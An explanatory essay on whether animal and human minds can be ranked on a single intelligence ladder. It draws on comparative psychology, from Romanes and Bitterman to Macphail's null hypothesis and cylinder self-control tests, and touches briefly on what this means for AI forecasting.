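# Whether animal and human intelligence lie on a single ladder

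## What would it mean for all minds to stand on one ladder?

People often picture intelligence as a ladder, with mice on a low rung, cats somewhat higher, apes higher still and humans at the top. The picture goes back at least to Aristotle's scale of nature. Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour and cognition across species, call it the phylogenetic scale, a supposed ranking of living species from lower to higher. Some AI researchers now use its rungs as milestones for machines and speak of "cat-level" AI.

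Forecasters use the ladder to judge how far machines have climbed and how long the rest will take. If the rungs are not real, or if machines can skip them, forecasters lose this way of measuring progress.

### Three claims in one picture

The picture runs together three claims that need separate evidence.

The ranking claim is that a single number for intelligence puts every mind in order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model and reject it. They also point out that AI forecasting depends heavily on it. A graph of an "intelligence explosion" plots intelligence against time, which only makes sense if minds can be ranked in a single order.

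The nesting claim is that a mind on a higher rung can do everything that minds on lower rungs can do.

The sequence claim is that a developing mind or machine must reach the lower rungs before the higher ones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a simple version of this claim while at Meta, saying that dog-like or cat-like intelligence would come before human-like intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*.

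Many forecasts need more than any of these, because they depend on the distances between the rungs. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left-hand end, and argues that the gap between the two humans is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and the chimpanzee. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes the inference people draw from this, that getting a machine from the village idiot to Einstein should take little effort, so progress around human level will look very fast. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's drawing in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. The two agreed on the order but still disagreed about the gap. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017)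 suggests some measures, including the number of neurons and the amount of evolutionary work, and holds that the gap from mouse to chimpanzee is far larger than the human range on any of them. That may be so, but showing it requires such a measure, because a ranking gives only the order and not the size of the gaps.

Minds can be ranked on one ladder even if a higher mind is not better than a lower one at everything. A decathlon ranks athletes by total points, yet the champion may throw the javelin worse than the athlete who finishes last. Kevin Omland, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, observes that an echidna, a spiny egg-laying mammal, would easily beat any human at finding prey in a termite mound. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, notes that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators are better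 at arithmetic. Bostrom still thinks that minds fall into a rough order of general intelligence.

For minds to nest, the same tasks would have to be harder for all of them, and each mind would have to pass every task up to some level of difficulty and fail every task beyond it. You could then tell which tasks a species passed just from how many it passed. Statisticians call this pattern a Guttman scale. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) separate an agent's capability from its generality, which is how completely it succeeds on tasks up to a given level of difficulty. Two perfectly general agents would nest if the same tasks were hard for both, which is not the case for a bat and a human.

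Nesting also doesn't imply sequence. Suppose one rung is speaking only Dutch and the next is speaking both Dutch and Japanese. People on the upper rung can do everything people on the lower rung can, but someone who grew up speaking only Japanese and learned Dutch at thirty reached the upper rung without ever standing on the lower one. Conversely, a sequence can occur without nesting. Frogs start as tadpoles but lose their gills as they develop.

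If all minds stood on one scale, a machine whose score rose smoothly from a mouse's to a human's would at some moment have a cat's score, though it need not resemble a cat in any particular ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but not necessarily by the same path. The philosopher Susan Schneider makes a similar point about higher levels of intelligence, arguing that a machine need not match an ordinary human across ordinary cognitive tasks before it becomes superintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with her, but also deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

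### Living species are cousins

Some of the ladder's appeal comes from the mistaken idea that animals on the lower rungs are earlier stages in the evolution of the animals above them. Biologists draw evolution as a branching tree, and *Understanding Evolutionary Trees* (Gregory, 2008) explains how to read one. Living species sit at the tips of the branches. Any two branches, traced back, meet at a fork, which represents the most recent ancestor the two species share. The more recent the fork, the more closely the species are related. Traced back far enough, all the branches meet at the root.

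The order of the tips on an evolutionary tree has no meaning, because the branches at any fork can be rotated without changing which species share which ancestors. An illustrator who puts humans at the far right could rotate the forks to put mice there instead, and the tree would be just as accurate.

Humans and chimpanzees are related like two cousins who share a grandparent. Neither descends from the other, and both descend from an ancestor that was neither human nor chimpanzee. The chimpanzee line has presumably changed a good deal since the split, as has the human line.

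Even as a ranking of how closely animals are related to humans, the everyday ladder is wrong to place cats above mice. *Ancient evolutionary origins of epigenetic regulation associated with posttraumatic stress disorder*, a genetics paper, estimates that the human and chimpanzee lines split 7.2 million years ago. It puts the split between the line leading to humans and the line leading to rats and mice at 83.3 million years ago, and the split from a group that includes dogs, horses and cows at 92.0 million. The older date applies to cats too, since humans are equally related to cats and dogs, as Mark Springer, an emeritus professor, explains in Live Science's *Are we more closely related to cats or dogs?*. A mouse is therefore a closer relative of a human than a cat is.

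The lineages leading from that oldest shared ancestor to today's mice, cats and humans have also all been evolving for the same 92 million years, so none of them is "more evolved" than the others. Individual traits, though, can be old or new. The platypus's egg-laying, which it shares with reptiles, is ancient, but Omland lists its electricity-sensing bill and venomous spurs among its more recent adaptations. Even biologists sometimes treat a branch with few species that seems to split off early as if it were the ancestor of the rest, a habit *Tree thinking for all biology* (2008) calls the "primitive lineage fallacy".

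Every living person descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that runs back through human evolution, and it makes sense to arrange those ancestors by date. No living mouse or cat is in that line.

The sequence claim loses its most familiar example, because no lineage evolved from mouse to cat to ape. The ranking claim survives so far. Gregory writes that there is no scientifically defensible basis for ranking living species as higher and lower, which seems right as a statement about evolutionary standing. But a psychologist who orders species by their performance on tests is doing something closer to ordering cousins by height. Many still think this can work. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) dispute what they describe as the dominant view in comparative psychology. On that view, general abilities such as insight and problem solving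 vary by degree across the whole evolutionary tree and have arisen repeatedly through convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in distantly related lineages.

### Why several scores give only a partial order

So the ranking claim has to rest on what animals can do, which raises a problem of arithmetic. Suppose we score three invented species out of 10 on each of three tasks. Each species' row of scores is its capability profile, which lists how well it does on each ability without averaging them.

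| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total, equal weights | Total, task 1 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Species B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 | 21 |
| Species C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 12 |

Species A and B each match or beat species C on every task, so C ranks below both, whatever positive weights anyone gives the tasks.

The order of A and B, however, depends on how the tasks are weighted. With equal weights, B wins by 17 to 16, but if task 1 counts double, A wins by 25 to 21. If task 1 has weight *w* and the other two tasks have weight 1, A totals 9*w* + 7 and B totals 4*w* + 13, so A leads when *w* exceeds 1.2. Task 3 makes no difference because A and B tie on it.

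Equal weighting depends on how the examiner happened to mark the tasks, so it isn't a neutral choice. If the examiner marks task 1 out of 20 instead of 10 and still adds up the raw scores, the task's weight doubles, even though nobody decided that it should.

In the same example, one mind can also rank above another without passing every task the other passes. B ranks above A when the tasks are weighted equally, but if the pass mark is 5, B fails task 1, which A passes comfortably.

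Mathematicians call this kind of arrangement a partial order, meaning that some pairs have a definite order and others have none. Without agreed weights, capability profiles can give only a partial order, and further testing tends to leave fewer pairs with a definite order. If we add a fourth task, such as digging for termites, on which C scores 6 and the others score 1 each, C beats both A and B at something. No pair is left that everyone must rank the same way, although C still has the lowest total when all tasks are weighted equally (15, against 17 for A and 18 for B). Once each of two species has beaten the other at something, no further test can restore a definite order between them.

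Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the linear model on the grounds that any single scale of general intelligence is arbitrary. Someone could sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight the types, and compute a score for some system of, say, 3.56. Someone else could use an equally plausible scheme and get a very different score.

That conclusion is probably too quick if it is meant to cover every comparison. The choice of weights is arbitrary when comparing A with B, but in the original three-task example it cannot change C's place. How often real species resemble A and B, and how often they resemble A and C, is an empirical question. If animals that did well on one task usually did well on the others, most sensible weightings would produce much the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for some of this, since they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent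 that the correlations between abilities are weak. They think the correlations are weak, but others disagree.

Some researchers prefer not to combine the scores at all. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) recommends comparing specific, measurable capacities instead of "intelligence". *In what sense are dogs special?* (2018) similarly avoids placing dogs in any single ranking, but still predicts real cognitive differences between species.

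### What evidence would bear on each claim

Evidence for the ranking claim would have to come from testing many species on many different tasks. Researchers would check whether species that do well on one task also tend to do well on the rest, and whether the resulting order stays the same when the tasks are weighted differently. They would also need to rule out contextual variables, which are differences in senses, body, motivation or experience that affect test scores but are not differences in intelligence. For example, an animal that is not hungry may ignore a puzzle with food inside, so its low score would not measure its ability to solve puzzles. An order that appeared only under one set of weights, or only when every test suited primate hands, would count against the claim.

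One solid counterexample refutes the strict nesting claim, and the bat and the echidna already provide it. A defender can reply that sonar is a sense and a sticky tongue is a body part, so neither has much to do with intelligence. But Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, present research that treats sensory processing as integral to cognition, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that leaving out vision would remove a huge part of what human minds do. A narrower nesting claim, about memory or reasoning for example, could still turn out to be true. Its defenders would have to choose the tasks before seeing the results, because otherwise they could drop every task on which the lower animal won.

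The sequence claim is the hardest to test. Ranking living animals can't test it, because none of them is a stage on the way to another. As Gregory notes, only historical data, or careful statistical inference about history, can establish an evolutionary trend. Even a complete record of the order in which human ancestors acquired their abilities would describe only one route, whereas the claim is that there is no other. To support the claim that minds must follow this route, someone would have to show that the higher abilities are built out of the lower ones, so that a mind without the lower ones could not have them.

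The test is more direct with machines, because researchers can watch the order in which abilities arrive. A machine that reached human level without first matching a cat would refute the single-ladder claim. Researchers have to decide beforehand what "human level" includes, because if the definition includes everything a cat can do, no machine could be a counterexample.

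## Why did comparative psychologists give up the phylogenetic scale?

Comparative psychologists gave up the phylogenetic scale because it wrongly treated living animals as a record of how intelligence evolved. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell made the case against it in 1969, more than a century after Darwin had replaced the ladder with a tree. By then some experiments supported the scale, including one set of results from the mid-1960s that fitted it almost perfectly.

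### From Aristotle to Romanes

Aristotle placed plants below animals and ranked the animals by complexity (Diogo, Ziermann and Linde-Medina, 2015, *A reflection on the scala naturae, phylogenetically basal clades, anatomically plesiomorphic taxa*). This ranking, later known as the scala naturae, or scale of nature, was not based on descent. Aristotle thought the order was fixed and that no kind of animal would ever move up it.

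Darwin's theory gave researchers a reason to treat the ladder as an evolutionary sequence. If humans descend from other animals, there should be some continuity between their minds. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, the psychologist Euan Macphail (1987) writes that early researchers widely believed they could still see in living animals some of the stages the human intellect had passed through.

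George Romanes, a younger associate of Darwin's, worked this idea out in detail in the 1880s. Tufts University's *Animal Cognition* reproduces the resulting table, which assigns groups of animals to numbered levels. Each level also has a list of new mental abilities and the age at which a human infant supposedly gets there. The upper levels for animals look like this:

| Level | Animals | Age of human infant | New intellectual ability |
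|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Apes and dogs | 15 months | Indefinite morality |
| 27 | Monkeys, cats and elephants | 12 months | Use of tools |
| 26 | Other carnivores, rodents, ruminants | 10 months | Understanding of mechanisms |
| 25 | Birds | 8 months | Recognition of pictures, understanding of words, dreaming |
| 24 | Ants, bees and wasps | 5 months | Communication of ideas |
| 23 | Reptiles, and octopuses and their relatives | 4 months | Recognition of persons |
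| 22 | Higher crustaceans | 14 weeks | Reason |
| 21 | Fish and amphibians | 12 weeks | Association by similarity |

Romanes's scale already resembles the everyday ladder, with rodents at level 26, cats at 27 and apes at 28. Romanes held that the levels rank the animals, that each level adds abilities to those below it, and that human infants pass through the levels in order. Some of the placements now look strange, such as ants above reptiles, and dogs on the same level as apes but one above monkeys.

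Romanes had no experiments to support most of this. He relied on anecdotes and described animal thought in human terms. In *On Why There Are So Few Comparisons in Comparative Psychology*, Mackenzie (1989) calls this a flaw that later researchers had to overcome, but still admires the aim, which was to work out how behaviour had evolved and to fit human thought into that history.

### Why psychologists stopped comparing species

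According to the psychologist M. E. Bitterman's *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (1975), Edward Thorndike gave similar laboratory tasks to fish, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys. The monkeys seemed to learn more than the cats, and faster, but all the animals learned in much the same way. Thorndike concluded that the underlying process might be the same in every species, including humans.

This conclusion made comparing species look pointless, because if learning works the same way in all animals, a psychologist can study it in whichever one is convenient. For most American laboratories that was the albino rat. Frank Beach complained about this narrowing in 1950. Tolman (1989), in *The General Psychological Crisis and Its Comparative Psychological Resolution*, recalls that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz wrote in the same year that, as far as he knew, an American journal with "comparative"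 in its title had never published a really comparative paper.

The phylogenetic scale still remained in use. Harry Harlow, one of the best-known psychologists of the period, wrote in 1958 that animals' ability to solve learning problems would roughly match their positions on the scale.

### Bitterman's fish and rats

Bitterman thought psychologists had taken Thorndike's view on faith. To test it, he and his colleagues compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. Bitterman asked whether the same change in conditions affected each species in the same way. Error counts alone would have been misleading, because hunger or eyesight can change a score.

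One of the two main tasks was serial reversal learning. The animal learns that, say, red brings food and green does not. Once it has learned this, the experimenter keeps swapping the colours back and forth. A rat makes fewer errors on later reversals than on early ones, as if it had learned something about reversals in general. Goldfish in the early experiments did not improve from one reversal to the next.

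The other task was probability learning. Suppose red is the correct choice on a random 70 per cent of trials and green on the rest. Rats and monkeys tend to choose red nearly every time or follow another system, such as picking whatever was correct on the previous trial. A goldfish typically chooses red on about 70 per cent of trials, in no detectable pattern. Psychologists call this random probability matching. A fish that matches is right on its first choice with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, compared with 0.7 for an animal that always chooses red. The fish doesn't lose any food by matching, though, because Bitterman let the animals correct their mistakes and every trial ended in a reward.

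"Rat-like" performance therefore meant improving over reversals, or choosing systematically in the probability task. "Fish-like" performance meant failing to improve, or matching at random. Bitterman ran each task in a spatial version, where the animal chose between places, and a visual version, where it chose between things like colours. Macphail's summary of the results, which Bitterman published in 1965, gives this table:

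| | Spatial reversal | Spatial probability | Visual reversal | Visual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Rat-like | Rat-like | Rat-like | Rat-like |
| Rat | Rat-like | Rat-like | Rat-like | Rat-like |
| Pigeon | Rat-like | Rat-like | Rat-like | Fish-like |
| Turtle | Rat-like | Rat-like | Fish-like | Fish-like |
| Fish | Fish-like | Fish-like | Fish-like | Fish-like |

The table forms a perfect Guttman scale, the pattern we would expect if each animal had all the abilities of those below it. Bitterman took it to show that "as we ascend the phyletic scale" the new ways of learning appear in spatial problems before visual ones. *The Evolution of Intelligence*, a popular account published in Scientific American the same year, had a summary line about animals on "various rungs of the evolutionary ladder".

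It also seemed to fit that rats match at random if they have lost much of their cortex at an early age, although normal rats do not. Bitterman suggested that an older process, like that of a fish, might still be at work in the rat, hidden by a newer one.

Later reversal experiments showed that goldfish could improve under some conditions, such as when they had to strike a white target before each choice or when a light of the correct colour shone while they ate. Bitterman withdrew the conclusion that goldfish never improve. By 1975 he also listed painted turtles with pigeons and rats as animals that improve under a wide variety of conditions, which makes the turtle's halfway place in the table look less secure.

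He still suspected that goldfish learned reversals differently, and had some evidence for it. The pigeons improved partly because, after several reversals, they remembered less of the previous problem when the next one began, so it interfered less. The goldfish showed no such decline in memory.

### The argument of 1969

Hodos and Campbell used Bitterman's work as their main example in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*. Their objection would have applied even if every cell in the table had been right. It runs roughly as follows:

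1. Goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys sit at separate tips of the evolutionary tree, so they are not a line of descent.
2. A series of animals can show how a trait changed over time only if it follows a line of descent or can reasonably stand in for one.
3. So the differences between goldfish, rats and monkeys don't show the steps by which intelligence evolved.

In the words Macphail quotes, such comparisons "do not permit generalizations to be made about the evolution of intelligence".

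Suppose a rat passes some test and a goldfish fails it. Their last common ancestor may have lacked the ability and the rat's line later gained it, or the ancestor may have had it and the goldfish's line later lost it. The test results would be the same either way, so calling the rat "higher" amounts to assuming that the rat's line gained the ability.

The textbook writer Russ Dewey (2007) argues that rats, cats, monkeys and humans each have their own way of thinking. Placing them on a ladder wrongly suggests that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, and a slightly smarter cat like a monkey.

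Hodos and Campbell thought the phylogenetic scale had left comparative psychology without a theory, and that psychologists were comparing animals merely "for the sake of comparison". They wanted psychologists to choose species for a reason. To learn how an ability evolved, you would compare animals within one lineage, ideally close relatives that differ in that ability. If only one of several related rodent species stores food for the winter, and that species also remembers places better, its memory probably changed along with the storing. To learn what an ability is for, you would compare separate lineages that faced similar pressures. Bats and dolphins both find prey with sonar, and their common ancestor almost certainly lacked it, so other traits they share may be related to hunting by sound.

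### What distant relatives can still show

Bitterman was unimpressed by the critique, which he called "surprisingly influential" in 1975. He argued that psychologists can learn about evolution by studying distantly related animals. Biologists infer the bodies of extinct animals from those of their living descendants, and he saw no reason why psychologists couldn't do the same with behaviour.

Random probability matching shows how a family tree can help reconstruct the evolution of a behavior. Goldfish, turtles and pigeons sometimes match at random, while normal rats and monkeys never did in the experiments Bitterman reviewed. The goldfish's line split from the others first, and the mammals' line later split from the one leading to turtles and birds. If the common ancestor of all five matched at random, a single change in the mammals' line explains the results. That is simpler than the alternative,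 in which matching arose at least twice, once in the line leading to goldfish and again in the line leading to turtles and birds.

That is a valid inference about evolution, as long as the difference between the species isn't a product of the test conditions. It relies only on the evolutionary tree and doesn't need the ladder.

The ladder can also mislead researchers about how a trait evolved. Rats trained with large rewards give up sooner when the food stops than rats trained with small ones, whereas goldfish trained with large rewards keep going longer. Pigeons appear to behave like rats, and turtles like goldfish. On a ladder with turtles below pigeons, giving up sooner looks like a single step up. Bitterman thought this pattern, too, fitted the animals' evolutionary history without the trait having been lost or having evolved twice. But biologists now accept that turtles are more closely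 related to pigeons than to rats, so the pattern requires at least two changes. Either birds and mammals evolved the trait independently, or their common ancestor had it and turtles lost it.

Macphail accepts the critique of the scale but rejects the charge that comparative psychology had no theory. Bitterman wanted to know whether Thorndike was right that all animals learn in the same way. One solid difference between any two species would show that he was wrong, and it is sensible to look for one between distantly related species with different ways of life.

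### Anagenesis and grades

Several psychologists tried to keep the idea of higher and lower animals without placing them all on a single line. Their main concept was anagenesis, or improvement within a lineage. Gilbert Gottlieb, one of its leading defenders, defined it as the progressive evolution of adaptive behaviour, learning ability or intelligence. Separate lineages that improve in similar ways can reach the same grade, a level of organisation that animals can share without being close relatives. Birds and mammals, for example, became warm-blooded independently, so a biologist could put them in one grade.

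Grades avoid the mistake about ancestry because a lower grade need not have given rise to a higher one. In papers published in 1990 and 1991, Campbell and Hodos objected that evolutionary scientists had no agreed definition of anagenesis and that nobody had satisfactorily defined evolutionary progress.

Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, replied that progress can mean increasing complexity, which biologists can measure by counting the types of parts in an organism. This defines progress, but that count is a poor guide to how well an animal learns. The biologists Greenberg quotes for the measure also promise only a "partial ordering of species".

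For behaviour, Greenberg relies on T. C. Schneirla, who ranked animals by how far experience can change what they do. Schneirla and Ethel Tobach divided behaviour into five levels and put all primates together at the top. Greenberg would split the top level into primates that don't use language, apes that do, and humans. The classification is usable, though Greenberg admits that such schemes are partly subjective. The top of the scale depends on choosing language as the dividing line, and humans would not be there if the criterion were bats' sonar.

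Greenberg also points out that comparisons between distant species have been fruitful whatever their ancestry, and quotes Tobach on the drug thalidomide. Testing it on sea urchin eggs instead of adult mammals would reportedly have kept it off the market. If so, that is a good argument for studying sea urchins, and it doesn't depend on ranking them above or below mice.

A deeper difficulty is that "progress" generally means change for the better, which combines a description with a value judgement, as *Values in evolutionary biology* explains. Someone who ranks grades by brain size or flexibility still has to say why more of either is better, and it might not be better for a well-adapted goldfish.

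Macphail argues that grades could show the stages of evolution only if intelligence grew in every lineage by adding the same mechanisms in the same order, with each new mechanism depending on the earlier ones. A living animal could then show what an earlier stage was like, even if it belonged to a different branch. One sign of this would be that the "advanced" species had everything the other had, plus something extra, and Bitterman's table seemed to fit that pattern. But two species can also reach different levels of ability by different routes, and Macphail sees little value in speaking of grades until someone has ruled that out.

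### Whether the ladder is really gone

Tolman (1989) thought that comparative psychology had survived its critics and understood evolution better because of them. But some of the language of the scale has persisted. In *Scala naturae*, Ullrich, Mittelbach and Liebal (2017) examined 915 journal articles that compared species to study the evolution of language or communication. Articles about groups traditionally ranked as "high" used more words implying directed progress than articles about other groups. Articles that described their subject as "language" or "speech" also tended to stress human uniqueness, and covered a narrower range of species than those about "communication".

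Ullrich and colleagues found no clear evidence that researchers actively promoted a norm of progress. They suspect an indirect influence left over from history. That seems fair, because word counts don't measure what an author believes about evolution, and a biologist may write "higher primates" out of habit and still draw the evolutionary tree correctly.

Diogo and colleagues argue that evolutionary biologists have tended to go too far the other way in abandoning the scale of nature.

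### Which claims the 1969 argument refutes

The argument refutes the evolutionary version of the sequence claim, that human ancestors passed through a goldfish stage, then a rat stage, then a monkey stage. It doesn't settle whether some abilities must come before others. Romanes's column of infant ages is also a separate matter, because psychologists can check it by watching children develop.

The nesting claim is about what animals can do now, so their ancestry has no direct bearing on it. Listing the species in Bitterman's table alphabetically would not change how well it supports nesting.

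Species could also still be ranked by intelligence without the phylogenetic scale. Macphail, who thinks Hodos and Campbell were justified in criticizing the scale, says it would be reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems.

When psychologists gave up the phylogenetic scale, the claim that species can be ranked by intelligence lost its independent support. While they believed in the scale, they had an order of species before they ran any tests, and a test that put pigeons above monkeys would have looked like a bad test. Now any order has to come from the tests themselves. Macphail's 1982 survey of the experiments found no demonstrated difference in intellect among vertebrates other than humans, which would rank goldfish, rats and chimpanzees equally.

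## Can one test rank species fairly?

Macphail went further in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) than in his 1982 survey. He proposed that, until someone showed otherwise, psychologists should assume that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. He called this the null hypothesis. He made an exception for humans, whose advantage he thought might come entirely from an inborn device for learning language. If he was right, the ladder has only two rungs, with humans on the upper one and all other vertebrates on the lower.

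The hypothesis rules out two kinds of difference. In a qualitative difference, one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks. In a quantitative difference, both species have the mechanism, but one uses it more efficiently and so learns faster or ends up making fewer errors.

Macphail's main reason was that any gap in test scores might come from a contextual variable, such as hunger or poor eyesight, and that nobody could ever rule out all such variables. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes the claim that there is "no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables".

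Macphail also had a reason to expect similar minds in very different animals. An animal in any habitat does better if it learns what causes what, and he suggested that vertebrates in general learn this by forming associations between events.

### When better conditions close the gap

An old comparison between monkeys and rats shows why his worry is reasonable. Experimenters gave monkeys a long series of problems, each a choice between two new objects, only one of which brought a reward. The first choice in each problem is a guess, but an animal that has learned how the problems work can then stay with the object if it brought a reward and switch if it didn't. On early problems the monkeys got the second choice right about 65 per cent of the time, rising to about 98 per cent after about 60 problems. Rats given similar objects reached only about 75 per cent after 78 problems.

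Monkeys did better than rats when the test used objects, but rats don't see especially well and have an excellent sense of smell. When other experimenters replaced the objects with odours, the rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys, according to *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans* (Zentall, 2021).

*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, by Michael Colombo and Damian Scarf, describes a similar case with pigeons. In a matching task, the animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to choose the circle over another shape. To test whether it has learned a general rule about sameness, the experimenter switches to new shapes or colours. After training on just two stimuli, monkeys matched the new stimuli correctly, but pigeons mostly didn't.

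The pigeons may have been memorising whole displays. With two stimuli, A and B, there are only four displays to learn, because either stimulus can be the sample and the match can be on the left or the right. With three stimuli there are twelve (three possible samples, two possible wrong answers for each, and two sides), so a general rule saves more effort. Experimenters therefore trained pigeons on three stimuli and made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared. These pigeons did as well with new stimuli as the monkeys had.

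Colombo and Scarf conclude that Macphail was right to deny qualitative differences between species but wrong to deny quantitative ones. The pigeons needed special arrangements that the monkeys didn't, and Colombo and Scarf take this to be a real difference in flexibility. They suggest that the main difference in "intelligence" between animals is how carefully an experimenter has to account for contextual variables.

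Species could be ranked by how fussy they are about test conditions, with the least fussy at the top. This has some appeal, since coping with unfamiliar conditions is part of what most people mean by intelligence. But how fussy an animal seems depends on which test the experimenter starts with. Rats needed a special arrangement because the original test used objects to look at. If psychologists had begun with odours, monkeys would probably have needed one instead.

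### Whether anything could refute the null hypothesis

Zentall is sympathetic to Macphail but admits that it may be impossible to show that Macphail's null hypothesis is false. Passing a test shows that an animal can do what the test requires, but when an animal fails, a defender of the hypothesis can always suggest another contextual variable that nobody has checked.

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, try to get around this by deriving a prediction from the hypothesis. Closely related species tend to have similar senses and habits, so a test that suits one should usually suit the other. If contextual variables caused all the gaps in scores, the gaps should therefore be larger between more distantly related species.

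Closely related species don't always get similar results on a test. In one test, an experimenter hides food in a container, moves the container behind several screens, leaves the food behind one of them and then shows the animal that the container is empty. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can work out where the food must be. Lemurs fail, although they are much more closely related to apes than crows are. Ring doves fail a similar test, although they are more closely related to crows than apes are.

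The argument makes the null hypothesis less plausible, but I doubt that a defender would have to abandon it. The argument assumes that contextual variables follow ancestry, and some may not. For example, crows, parrots and apes all handle objects often, so they might share an advantage in tests with containers, however distantly they are related.

Stronger evidence is that lemurs and ring doves pass an easier version of the test, in which they can see the food as it moves. This suggests that they want the food, can follow the experimenter's movements and know how to search. Bastos and Taylor recommend including such baseline tests routinely. If an animal passes the baseline and fails the main test, a contextual variable may still explain the failure, but it has to be one that affects only the main test, which leaves far fewer candidates.

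They also recommend Bayesian statistics, which can distinguish data that support "no difference" from data too sparse to support any conclusion. That would help with small samples, but it would not show whether a low score came from poor memory or poor eyesight.

In an editorial for a journal issue about Macphail's hypothesis, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) report that virtually all contributors accepted that there are no qualitative differences between species, while most thought there are quantitative ones. So a ranking by degree is still possible, and the practical question is whether any test can measure the quantitative differences without also measuring eyesight, paws and previous experience.

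### The transparent cylinder

One simple test has produced scores for more than 40 species. An experimenter first lets the animal find food inside an opaque tube that is open at both ends. Once the animal has gone in through an end on four out of five trials, the experimenter swaps the tube for a transparent one, so that the animal can see the food right in front of it. It passes a trial if it still goes round to an end and fails if it touches the front of the tube first, though it gets to eat the food either way. It usually has ten trials, and its score is the percentage it passes.

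The idea is that seeing the food tempts the animal to reach straight for it, and that an animal with good impulse control will resist.

Evan MacLean and colleagues used the cylinder in *The evolution of self-control* (2014), a study of 567 animals from 36 species. They also used the A-not-B task, which the psychologist Jean Piaget invented for human infants. In their version, the animal learns to find food under cup A, at one end of a row of three cups. The experimenter then moves the food to the cup at the other end while the animal watches. Squirrels and gerbils tended to return to cup A, according to *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley.

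Across all the species, absolute brain volume predicted success better than any other factor the researchers tested. Brain size relative to body size had no significant effect overall, though it predicted scores among primates. Social group size was not a strong predictor. Great apes did best, which roughly fits the everyday idea of a ladder.

However, 23 of the 36 species in the sample were primates and only seven were birds, and MacLean and colleagues warned that the results might not generalise.

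### Crows with the scores of apes

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder task with three species from the crow family. Adding their results to the ten best species from the 2014 study gives this order:

| Species | Trials passed | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
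| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97.0% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95.0% | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95.0% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92.0% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0% | 89.0 |
| Domestic dog | 79.1% | 87.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |
| Western scrub-jay | 76.7% | 2.9 |

Chimpanzees and ravens both passed every trial, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large as a raven's. Jackdaws, whose brains are about the size of a large grape, scored higher than bonobos and gorillas.

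Even without the three new birds, the order in the table follows brain size only loosely. Gorillas have the largest brains in it but rank below capuchin monkeys and coyotes. A correlation across 36 species can hold despite such exceptions, and Kabadayi and colleagues found that birds with larger brains tended to score higher. But brain volume clearly can't be used to compare mammals with birds on this test. Neuron counts may work better, since birds pack neurons more densely than mammals do.

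The tie at the top is also weak evidence that chimpanzees and ravens control their impulses equally well. Nobody can score more than 100 per cent, so a test that both species find easy can't show which has more control, just as asking two adults to add 2 and 3 can't show which is better at arithmetic. The order in the middle of the table is weak evidence too, because only a few trials separate species there. The whole raven score comes from five birds and 50 trials.

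### Experience and speed of learning

Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin tested an even smaller bird, the great tit, whose brain is about 3 per cent the size of a raven's and 0.1 per cent the size of a chimpanzee's. They caught wild birds in southern Sweden and divided 33 of them into three groups. For two days before training, one group had a small transparent wall in the cage, another had a transparent cylinder with no food in it, and the third had neither.

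Great tits that had lived with a cylinder passed 80 per cent of their trials. The other two groups did equally badly, together passing 61 per cent, so getting used to a flat transparent wall made no difference. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin treat 80 per cent as the fairer figure in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018), because the crows in the earlier study had grown up around transparent objects. That figure would put great tits level with rhesus macaques. Zebra finches, whose brains are about the same size as great tits', had scored 52 per cent in the 2014 study, and song sparrows 27 per cent.

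Two days with an empty tube therefore made a difference of 19 percentage points, about the same as the gap between bonobos and the lower-scoring western scrub-jays. Isaksson and colleagues note that the 2014 paper doesn't say how much experience its animals had with transparent objects. Some of its low scores may come from animals that hadn't encountered clear plastic before. Kabadayi and colleagues found that four of the seven bird species in that study improved significantly over the course of their trials.

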